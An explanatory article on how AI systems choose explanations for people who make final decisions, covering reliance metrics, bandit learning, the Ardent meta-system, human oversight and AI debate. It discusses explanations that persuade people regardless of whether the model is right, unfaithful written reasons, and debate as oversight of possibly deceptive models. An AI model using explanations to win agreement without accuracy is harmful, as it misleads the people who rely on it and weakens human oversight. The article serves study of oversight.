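# Learning which explanations help a person decide with an AI model, and whether it improves their accuracy

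## How a model advises a person who decides

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Doctors, judges and recruiters already use such recommendations, and their institutions keep a person in charge partly in the hope that people will catch the model's mistakes. The recommendation often comes with an explanation, which is meant to help the person judge whether the model is right in a particular case. People differ in which explanations they like and which ones help them, so researchers have built systems that try to learn these differences and choose explanations for each person. It is hard to decide what such a system should learn, because the explanation a person likes best may not be the one that changes their mind, and neither is necessarily the one that makes them right more often.

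### One blurry picture

In *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) asked volunteers to label small, blurry photographs. One participant thought a picture showed a ginger cat, but the model labelled it a frog. As an explanation, the participant was shown the training picture closest to this one by the model's internal measurements. That picture was of a frog, and seeing it persuaded the participant that the model might be right.

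The episode has four steps: an initial answer, the model's answer, an explanation and a final decision. The explanation helped the participant correct a mistake if the picture showed a frog but pushed them towards one if it showed a cat, and the participant could not tell the two situations apart.

In many real decisions, the person sees the case and the model's advice together, without first answering alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this the concurrent set-up, as opposed to the sequential one in the frog example. They prefer it because it is closer to practice, and they point out that people who have committed to a first guess may cling to it. But the concurrent set-up doesn't show what the person would have answered alone, so experimenters mostly choose the sequential one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate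 Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found the sequential set-up in 20 of them.

### Styles of explanation

An explanation style is a kind of explanation, and an explainer is a method that produces one. Four styles come up again and again.

- Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that weighed most in the model's output, for instance as a heat map over a photograph of a bird.
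- Similar examples are other cases that the model treats as close to this one, like the frog above.
- A counterfactual presents a change that would have altered the output. One explainer in the study by Chan and colleagues searches for the smallest patch of the picture that, once covered, makes the model answer differently.
- A written reason is an argument in ordinary language. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had a language model play an experienced German car appraiser and argue briefly that a seller's asking price was reasonable or too high.

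Two explainers of the same style can show different things, because there are several ways to calculate which pixels mattered. They can also differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Most explainers for complex models only approximate those models. Written reasons can also be unfaithful, because a language model can produce a fluent argument for an answer it reached in another way.

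People can prefer one style of explanation but decide more accurately with another. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants often called highlighted features easier to use and interpret, but were more accurate with examples.

### Overreliance, underreliance and complementarity

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,500 people. Explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right but lowered it when the model was wrong, which cancelled most of the gain. None of the explanations did significantly better than showing only the model's confidence.

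The usual goal is complementarity, which means that the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines this as the team having a smaller loss on a given set of cases than both the person and the model. This standard is relative, so a poor judge and a poor model can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also applies only to past cases with known answers, so it cannot show whether a person should accept the model's advice on a new case. Schoeffer and colleagues use a looser definition, under which the team only has to outperform the model.

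A little bookkeeping shows where an explanation can act. Sort all cases by who was right at the start, and ignore the possibility that the person ends up with a third answer that neither party proposed (Ferrario and colleagues note that this does happen). Then:

final accuracy = share where both are right
+ share where only the person is right × (1 − rate of switching there)
+ share where only the model is right × rate of switching there

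The table uses a hypothetical set of 100 cases in which the person alone would get 70 right and the model alone 80. It compares a person who switches to the model's answer selectively with one who switches nearly always.

| Who is right at the start | Cases | Correct at switching rates of 0.2 and 0.6 | Correct at switching rates of 0.8 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the person | 15 | 12 | 3 |
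| Only the model | 25 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 80.5 |

In each column heading, the first switching rate applies to cases where only the person was right, and the second to cases where only the model was right. If the person and the model give the same wrong answer in the last five cases, agreement with the model rises from 78% to 94.5% between the columns, but accuracy falls because the extra switching corrects 7.5 wrong answers and makes 9 right answers wrong. A person who always knew when to switch would get 95 cases right.

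The skills of the person and the model fix the four shares, so on any given set of cases an explanation can change only the two switching rates. Suppose it raises both by the same amount, persuading people more often without helping them tell when the model is right. Accuracy then changes by that amount times the difference between the model's accuracy and the person's. In the example, raising both rates by 0.1 adds one correct case in a hundred. An explanation that merely convinces people will therefore raise their score whenever the model is more accurate than they are, so a higher score is weak evidence that they understood more.

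Mishra and colleagues seem to have observed this. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with a model that was right 75% of the time. Accuracy was 61.8% among people who saw only the model's overall verdict, and 66.9% among people who also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with written reasons for each verdict. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), though the experiment's four groups did not differ detectably in how often they overrode wrong advice. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the model. The experiment recorded no initial answers, so these rates don't measure how often people switched their answers after seeing the advice.

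People who follow a model equally often can also differ widely in accuracy. In the journal version of their paper, *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, Schoeffer and colleagues imagine ten yes-or-no decisions in which a model is right seven times and a person follows it seven times. The person's accuracy is 100% if they follow exactly the seven correct recommendations, but 40% if the three they reject are all correct. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would average 58%.

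Researchers therefore report the two switching rates separately where they can. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switched their answer when only the model was right, and "relative self-reliance" is how often they kept their answer when only they were right. Casolin and colleagues measured both with 274 people who identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with a model that was right in 7 of 12 cases. The participants were divided into groups, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

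| Shown with the model's answer | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Features and examples | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups achieved complementarity on average, including the one with no explanations. People who saw examples accepted good advice more readily but also gave up more of their own right answers. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any style of explanation improved reliance compared with showing the prediction alone. These are averages over different people, so they don't show whether a particular participant would have done better with another style. Developers who build systems to personalise explanations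 are betting that many people would.

### Five signals a system can learn from

To choose an explanation that is likely to help a person decide, a system needs feedback from that person. It can use a rating, a pairwise comparison, a ranking, the person's final decision, or whether that decision was correct.

A rating is a score, say from 1 to 5, for how clear or trustworthy an explanation seems. Ratings are easy to collect and capture how strongly someone feels, but they may not track how well that person performs. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them first the model's answer, then its explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% after the explanation was added. Self-rated confidence hardly changed when the answer appeared, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81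 with the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve. In their separate experiment with logic questions, however, written reasons from a language model received the highest ratings for clarity and also led to the highest accuracy, 72.5% against 48.5% for the answer alone. High ratings therefore sometimes coincide with better accuracy, but it is impossible to tell when from the ratings alone.

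Self-reported reliance is also only a moderate guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and the correlation doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

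In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two explanations and picks the one they prefer. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that people find this easier than scoring and answer more consistently over time, because scores are an odd way to express a preference and vary with mood. Each answer shows which explanation the person prefers, but not by how much.

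In a ranking, the person puts all the options in order. Zintgraf and colleagues had people build the list by adding one item at a time. This gave their method as many comparisons as a series of separate pairs, and it produced a complete order, which separate pairs usually don't. Their users also liked ranking best. The study was about choices between plans with competing goals, so its results apply to explanations only by analogy. A person can rank five explanations even if none of them would help.

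Giving a final decision takes the person no extra effort. Comparing it with their initial answer shows whether they moved towards the model, which is evidence about what convinces them. The initial answer and the advice often already match, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred in those cases. For the same reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) restricts its "switch fraction", the share of decisions in which people adopt the model's answer, to cases that began in disagreement. In the 100-case example, the switch fraction rises from 45% to 86% while accuracy falls, so a system that recorded only switches would rate the worse column as the better one.

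Correctness is the only signal tied directly to accuracy, and it is the hardest to get. It requires knowing the true answer, which in medicine or lending may arrive months later or never. A correct decision also doesn't show by itself whether the model helped, because the person may have been right from the start. Useful cases are scarce too. The model in the bird experiment was wrong five times, so each participant could keep a right answer against bad advice at most five times. That is very little data for learning one person's habits, let alone those habits under several styles of explanation.

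### From comparisons to a ranking

Pairwise answers are noisy. The same person may choose the heat map on Monday and the similar example on Tuesday. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such answers into a ranking by giving each option i a hidden score u_i. The probability that the person prefers option i to option j depends only on the difference between their scores:

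P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that the person will choose each one half the time. If similar examples have a score of 1 and heat maps a score of 0, it predicts that the person will choose the example 73% of the time. If counterfactuals have a score of −0.5, it predicts that the person will choose the example over them 82% of the time and the heat map over them 62% of the time. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, then sorts the options by score. For instance, if a person chooses one option over another seven times in ten, the gap between their scores is about 0.85. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so one score can be fixed at zero.

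Five explanations form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The system doesn't need to ask about all ten, because every answer informs the shared scores. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores already predict that A will beat C. This assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices. Someone who prefers examples for animals and written reasons for vehicles doesn't fit this assumption, unless the system keeps separate scores for the two kinds of picture. After a single comparison, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite, so practical systems start by assuming that the scores are fairly close together.

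### Trying explanations and using the best one

A system that learns while people work has to choose an explanation for every new case. Suppose it has shown someone similar examples 20 times, with a good outcome 12 times (60%), and a heat map 5 times, with a good outcome twice (40%). If the system always uses the explanation with the higher success rate, it may never show the heat map again, even though five trials are too few to conclude that the heat map is worse. But each further trial of the heat map may give the person a worse explanation for a decision that matters. Statisticians call trying the uncertain option "exploration" and using the option with the best record so far "exploitation".

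Thompson sampling chooses which option to show partly by chance. For each option, the system keeps a probability distribution over its true success rate, and the distribution narrows with more trials. The system draws one value at random from each distribution, shows the option with the highest value, and updates that option's distribution with the result. With the numbers above and no prior information about either option, it would show the heat map about 22% of the time, and less often if the heat map kept failing. Ardent, the system that Chan and colleagues built and tested on the blurry pictures, uses a variant of this method.

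The upper confidence bound method chooses without randomness. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and shows the option with the highest total. In the standard version, UCB1, the bonus is the square root of 2 ln(n) / n_i, where n is the number of trials so far and n_i is the number of trials of that option. Here the examples get 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17 and the heat map gets 0.40 + 1.13 = 1.53, so the system shows the heat map next. The totals only rank the options, so they can exceed 1 even though a success rate cannot. Each further trial of the heat map reduces its bonus, until the examples have the higher total.

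Both methods need someone to define a good outcome. If it is a high trust score, they converge on explanations that people say they trust. If it is agreement with the model, they converge on explanations that persuade people, even when the model is wrong. To search for explanations that make a person right more often, the system must receive feedback on whether each final decision was correct.

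## Why the person keeps the final decision, and when this protects

Chan and colleagues give a safety argument for leaving the final decision to a person. They have in mind decisions in places such as hospitals and criminal courts, where a mistake can do serious harm. The argument has four steps:

1. Models are often more accurate than experts, but they can fail in ways that developers struggle to detect during training.
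2. Some of these failures lead to mistakes that people find obvious, so a person who sees the model's answer can correct them.
3. If only the person can act, a bad recommendation does harm only when the person accepts it.
4. When an algorithm makes part of a decision, responsibility becomes unclear, and the incentives of developers and users may diverge. A person who makes the decision can answer for it.

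On this view, the person can stop the model's bad advice before it takes effect. Accountability gives people a reason to check the advice, but it doesn't prevent bad decisions by itself. Accountability is fair only if they had a realistic chance of spotting the mistake.

Explanations are supposed to help the person filter the model's answers more selectively. When the model is right and the person is wrong, Chan and colleagues want the explanation to justify the model's answer well enough for the person to adopt it. When the model is wrong and the person is right, the explanation should reveal that the model's answer makes no sense. The system could also warn the person that the model saw few similar cases in training. To reduce the risk of manipulation, they let the system show only the output of explainers that give some insight into the model, not arbitrary arguments. However, the system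 usually cannot determine whether the model or the person is right, and if it could, it could simply correct the answer.

### What the argument assumes

Giving a person the final decision protects against the model's bad answers only if the person and the model make different mistakes. The person also needs enough information and time to recognise a bad answer, and real freedom to reject it.

A person can formally make the final decision and still provide little protection against a model's errors. Suppose a hospital's model misreads X-rays from a new scanner. A radiologist who finds the same images confusing may make the same mistake and approve the model's answer. Another who sees only a risk score, without the image, has nothing to check it against. A third who must write a report to justify every override may accept answers they doubt.

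### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In total, the experiments gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

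The analysis expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people were better alone than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows this contrast with the same interface and an equally accurate model on different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the model 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the model 73% and the two together 90%.

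Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. Arithmetic is probably part of the explanation too, because someone who sometimes rejects a more accurate model's answers without being able to tell which are wrong will do worse than the model.

Most of the AI in those experiments is now old. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments, read them and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to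 0.20. The human checks of the agents' work were small, covering 30 papers at each stage, but the same pattern appeared in an almost entirely different set of experiments.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, experiments with AI explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them. The explanations may have helped people judge the advice, or they may have persuaded people to follow a model that was more accurate than they were. The two groups of experiments may also have differed in some other way. The 2026 analysis doesn't separate these possibilities.

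### Whether people notice a bad answer

Early experiments on explanations were a poor test of whether people catch a model's mistakes, because the models were much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone reached 87.0%, so removing the person would have improved the result.

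The experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* therefore used models about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. On beer reviews, people who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone. So people and the model made different mistakes, and people could use the difference to improve their accuracy without seeing an explanation. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

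The book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% on this task but lowered it on the other two. Most people working alone could correctly classify the book reviews that the model got wrong. The researchers suggest that participants saw the model make clear mistakes and came to rely on it less. This fits the safety argument, which concerns mistakes people find obvious. But participants also learned the correct answer after every case, which doctors and judges rarely do.

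Those models were small text classifiers, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. A more recent experiment points to a simpler problem, that people may not read the explanation at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would graduate and which would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the model's suggestion and then made a final decision. The model was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%). Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the important features as highlights, a bar chart or text.

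In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside an explanation. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and they had put it in the easiest case, where every participant already agreed with the model. But people seem to stop checking when the model agrees with them. Participants took about half as long over their final decision when the model agreed with their initial answer as when it disagreed, and they abandoned an answer that the model shared in only 0.68% of cases. People are therefore least likely to reconsider a mistake that the model also makes.

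When the model's answer differed from theirs, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, which is still slightly below the model's own.

People were more likely to change their minds when they saw text or bar charts than when they saw no explanation, but not always for good reason. Among people without experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched in 76.7% of cases where the model was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. The analysis was exploratory and some subgroups were small, but the results suggest that a detailed explanation can persuade people without making them more selective. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies of human oversight and also concludes that it is hard to help people judge an AI that they know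 is usually right.

Freedom to refuse is harder to study in online experiments, because participants can reject any of the model's answers without consequences. At work, a manager may require employees to justify every override, or blame them more for rejecting good advice than for following bad advice. These experiments probably overstate how freely people in such jobs reject the model's advice.

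### When the model is more accurate than the person

As models improve, an override becomes more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. But some mistakes are much worse than others, and a person whose overrides lower average accuracy may still prevent the worst ones. If all mistakes were equally bad, the person should eventually stop overriding the model.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into those who need urgent care and those who can wait, and gets 950 right. Of its 50 mistakes, 45 are ordinary, such as an unnecessary test, and do 1 unit of harm each. The other 5 are severe, such as sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and do 50 units of harm each. A nurse overrides the model 60 times, correcting 4 severe mistakes and 6 ordinary ones but turning 50 right answers into wrong ones. The table shows the outcome if all 50 new mistakes are ordinary, and if 4 of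 them are severe.

| | Model alone | With the nurse, no new severe mistakes | With the nurse, 4 new severe mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 45 | 89 | 85 |
| Severe mistakes | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Total cost | 295 | 139 | 335 |

If the nurse adds no severe mistakes, accuracy falls by four percentage points but the total harm falls by more than half. The overrides remove 4 severe mistakes and add 44 ordinary ones, so they are worthwhile whenever a severe mistake does more than 11 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If the nurse causes as many severe mistakes as they correct, the overrides only increase the number of ordinary mistakes, so they aren't worthwhile however harmful a severe mistake is.

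The case for human oversight of a more accurate model depends on which mistakes people catch. Average accuracy doesn't show this, and most experiments are too short to reveal it. If 5 cases in 1,000 contain a severe mistake, a random set of 50 cases has a 78% chance of containing none. To find out whether its staff catch severe mistakes, a hospital would have to track their overrides over a long period and record how serious each mistake was.

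### The person as judge in a debate

When the person and the model disagree, Chan and colleagues treat the exchange as a debate in which the person is both the model's opponent and the judge. They connect this to AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018 for overseeing systems with more knowledge than their overseers. Its proponents hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one consistently, so that the honest side tends to win.

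In a debate between two AI systems, each side has an equally capable opponent looking for flaws in its case. This may be the most important part of the method, and the comparison leaves it out. A person who disagrees with a single model has to find the flaws alone, and may have consulted the model because they know less. They also have to judge a dispute in which one of the answers is their own. Debate researchers use a single adviser as a control condition, called consultancy, and their results for it are more relevant to a system like Ardent than their debate results.

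*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single copy. The difference between the two arrangements was not statistically significant for the sceptics.

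The single adviser argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it at random. When it argued for the wrong answer, people who had started out right ended up wrong about half the time. So having the final say protected participants only weakly against a fluent adviser that was wrong, even though they could ask it questions.

Random assignment also makes a single adviser look worse than it would in ordinary use, where a model is usually right more than half the time. In these sessions, people's final answers were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would be as accurate as they were with the debate. Debate is therefore most attractive where nobody knows how often the model is right, or where the model might be deceptive.

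*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued the cases, which were about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements before and after the exchange. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no detectable difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

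Guessing would give 50%, so the debates brought people from below chance to somewhat above it. When the researchers asked about a related subject after the debate, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Small groups that used weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

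Carro and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments on debate. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Merely showing evidence for both answers may not improve accuracy either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, some participants also saw evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. They agreed with the unsure model less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

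On current evidence, debate helps human judges, but they still make many mistakes. Debate may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

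Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
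- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

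These rules cover the information a person has and their freedom to refuse. Article 14 doesn't specify how much time a person should have for each case or require evidence that the person catches the system's mistakes. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to catch them. In the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI followed wrong advice less often than others did (32.3% against 40.2%), but they also followed right advice slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%). The difference may be partly because they were more sceptical of the advice in general.

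Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 8, 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

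## Ardent: how it learns which explanations convince a person

Chan and colleagues describe Ardent, short for "argumentative decision support", as a meta-system, meaning a program that supervises the exchange between a person and the model that advises them. It controls only which explanations the person sees and in what order, and the person can still reject the model's answer. The only feedback Ardent receives is the person's final decision.

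### Four situations and five steps

Ideally, a meta-system would begin by working out who is right:

- If the person and the model are both right, further explanation wastes time.
- If the model is right and the person is wrong, the system should persuade the person.
- If the person is right and the model is wrong, it should encourage the person to ignore the model.
- If both are wrong, it can offer little guidance, though developers might still use the case to improve the model later.

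Ardent doesn't try to tell these situations apart. Chan and colleagues designed it for cases where the person and the model disagree, and it handles all disagreements in the same way. Each interaction has five steps:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The person states the action they intend to take, which is their initial answer.
3. The model proposes an action.
4. Ardent shows explanations of the model's proposal one at a time, for as long as the person wants more.
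5. The person ends the exchange and takes a final action, which may be their own initial answer, the model's proposal or something else.

### How an explanation changes a belief

To learn anything from the final decision, Ardent needs an account of how explanations lead to it. Chan and colleagues assume that the person has a degree of belief in each possible action being the best one, and revises these beliefs after every explanation:

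b_{t+1}[a] ∝ b_t[a] × t × q[e_t, x, a]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the case, and a is one of the possible actions.
- t is the number of the explanation, starting from 1.
- b_t[a] is the person's belief, just before explanation t, that a is the best action. Their initial belief is b_1[a].
- e_t is the explainer that produces explanation t.
- q[e_t, x, a] is the propensity, which measures how likely the person thinks they would be to see this explanation if a were the best action.
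- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the new beliefs, a computer divides the results for all the actions by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

The factor t in the published formula has no effect. It is the same for every action, so it cancels in this division.

Without the t, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence. With only two actions, an explanation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of its propensities for the two actions. Suppose someone thinks a cat and a frog are equally likely, and an explanation has a propensity of 10 for the frog and 1 for the cat. The odds of a frog change from 1:1 to 10:1, so belief in the frog rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. If the person's initial belief in the frog had been only 0.1, the same explanation would raise it to about 0.53.

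To interpret a decision, the system therefore needs information about how sure the person was at the start, but step 2 shows only which action they intended. Chan and colleagues say the person's initial beliefs are unknown, but their published algorithm estimates only the propensities.

At the end of the exchange, the person is assumed to choose each action with a probability equal to their belief in it. Someone who is 70% sure the answer is "frog" answers "frog" 70% of the time.

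Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so under this model the order of the explanations matters only because people may stop before they have seen them all. The model also treats each explanation as new evidence. Suppose two heat maps mark nearly the same pixels, and each triples the odds of the frog. The model predicts that an undecided person's belief rises to 0.75 after one heat map and 0.9 after both, even though the second may add almost no information.

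### Learning from the final decision alone

In the simplest uses of Thompson sampling, the system learns by counting. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard case in which each trial of an option succeeds or fails. The system keeps two numbers for each option and adds 1 to one of them after each trial. Those two numbers define the exact probability distribution over the option's success rate.

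Ardent cannot do this, because a single decision may follow several explanations. If someone looks at a heat map, a similar example and a counterfactual and then accepts the model's answer, any of the three may have convinced them, or all three together. The probability of their decision is a fraction whose numerator is the initial belief in the chosen action multiplied by the propensities of all the explanations for that action. The denominator is the sum of the same products over every possible action. Multiplying a standard distribution by this fraction gives a distribution with no simple formula, and each new decision adds another fraction to the product.

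An exact update would be easy to compute if people scored every explanation. Chan and colleagues chose not to ask for scores because they wanted to know whether an explanation changes what people do, rather than how clear people find it.

Ardent therefore approximates the distribution with a particle filter. Each particle is one complete guess at the propensities, with a number for every combination of explainer, case and action. Ardent keeps many particles and gives more weight to those that better predict the person's decisions. For Thompson sampling, it draws one particle at random, favoring those with more weight, and chooses explanations as if that guess were true.

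These guesses can become very large. With 5 explainers, 20 kinds of case and 10 possible actions, each particle contains 1,000 propensities, and each interaction provides only one decision to learn from. What the system learns about one kind of case doesn't carry over to another unless its starting assumptions link them. As a partial remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest that developers choose better starting guesses using records of decisions that people made after seeing random explanations, if an organisation has such records.

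### One round of the algorithm

A small example with two particles shows how a round works. For the frog, particle A gives similar examples a propensity of 10 and heat maps a propensity of 1, while particle B reverses these values. All propensities for the cat are 1, and each particle has a weight of 0.5. The person is undecided between the two animals but answers "cat".

1. The model proposes "frog".
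2. Ardent draws a particle at random, in this case A.
3. It sorts the explainers by their propensities for the frog in particle A, so it shows the similar example first and would show the heat map next.
4. The person accepts "frog" after seeing only the similar example.
5. Ardent calculates how probable this decision was under each particle, which gives 0.91 for A and 0.5 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.65 and 0.35.

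In the next case of the same kind, Ardent would start with the similar example 65% of the time. If the person had kept "cat" instead, the weights would have become 0.15 for A and 0.85 for B.

The system uses a form of interactive ranking. Over many rounds, it learns an order of explainers for one person without asking that person to rank the explainers or compare them in pairs.

The update doesn't use the fact that a person asked for a second explanation, though this is useful evidence. Someone who asks for the heat map after seeing the similar example probably didn't find the example convincing. But if the person had looked at both explanations before accepting "frog", the weights would not have changed, because both particles predict a belief of 0.91 after the pair.

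Ardent can also rank explainers poorly because it sorts them only by their propensity for the proposed answer. If that answer is the frog, an explanation with a propensity of 10 for both the frog and the cat doesn't change anyone's belief. Ardent would still rank it above an explanation with a propensity of 5 for the frog and 1 for the cat, which raises an undecided person's belief in the frog to 0.83.

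The real algorithm also creates new particles after every round. Otherwise, a few particles would soon have nearly all the weight, and the system could not try any other guesses. Ardent uses a method that the statisticians Jane Liu and Mike West published in 2001. It moves each particle slightly towards the average of them all, makes copies mainly of those that predicted the decision well, and adds a little random noise to each copy.

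The noise is just large enough to replace the variance lost when the particles move towards their average. If the movement multiplies every particle's distance from the average by α, the variance falls to α² times its original value, and the noise restores the missing share, 1 − α². The settings that Liu and West recommend, as *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in the nimble R Package* (2017) reports them, correspond to α between 0.974 and 0.995, so the noise supplies about 1% to 5% of the variance.

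Moving particles towards their average can distort the result. In the miniature example, the average gives both explainers a propensity of 5.5 for the frog, which matches neither guess. In a test on simulated epidemics in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025), Liu and West's method consistently overestimated the recovery rate, probably for this reason. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, Ardent needed about 1,000 particles to outperform random explanations reliably.

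### A simulated clinic

Chan and colleagues first tested Ardent on simulated clinicians who decide whether to treat patients. Some patients are usually healthy and need no treatment, and the others are susceptible to a disease and need it. The clinicians are right about 90% of the usually healthy patients but can only guess about the susceptible ones, while the model is strong on the susceptible patients and weak on the usually healthy ones.

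Nothing changes the clinicians' minds about the usually healthy patients. For susceptible patients, one of the two explainers has a propensity of 10 for treatment, and every other propensity is 1.

| Who decides | Accuracy for usually healthy patients | Accuracy for susceptible patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 90% | 50% |
| Model alone | 50% | 90% |
| Clinician with random explanations | 90% | 75% |
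| Clinician with the best explanations | 90% | 95% |
| Clinician with Ardent | 90% | 75% at first, rising to 95% |

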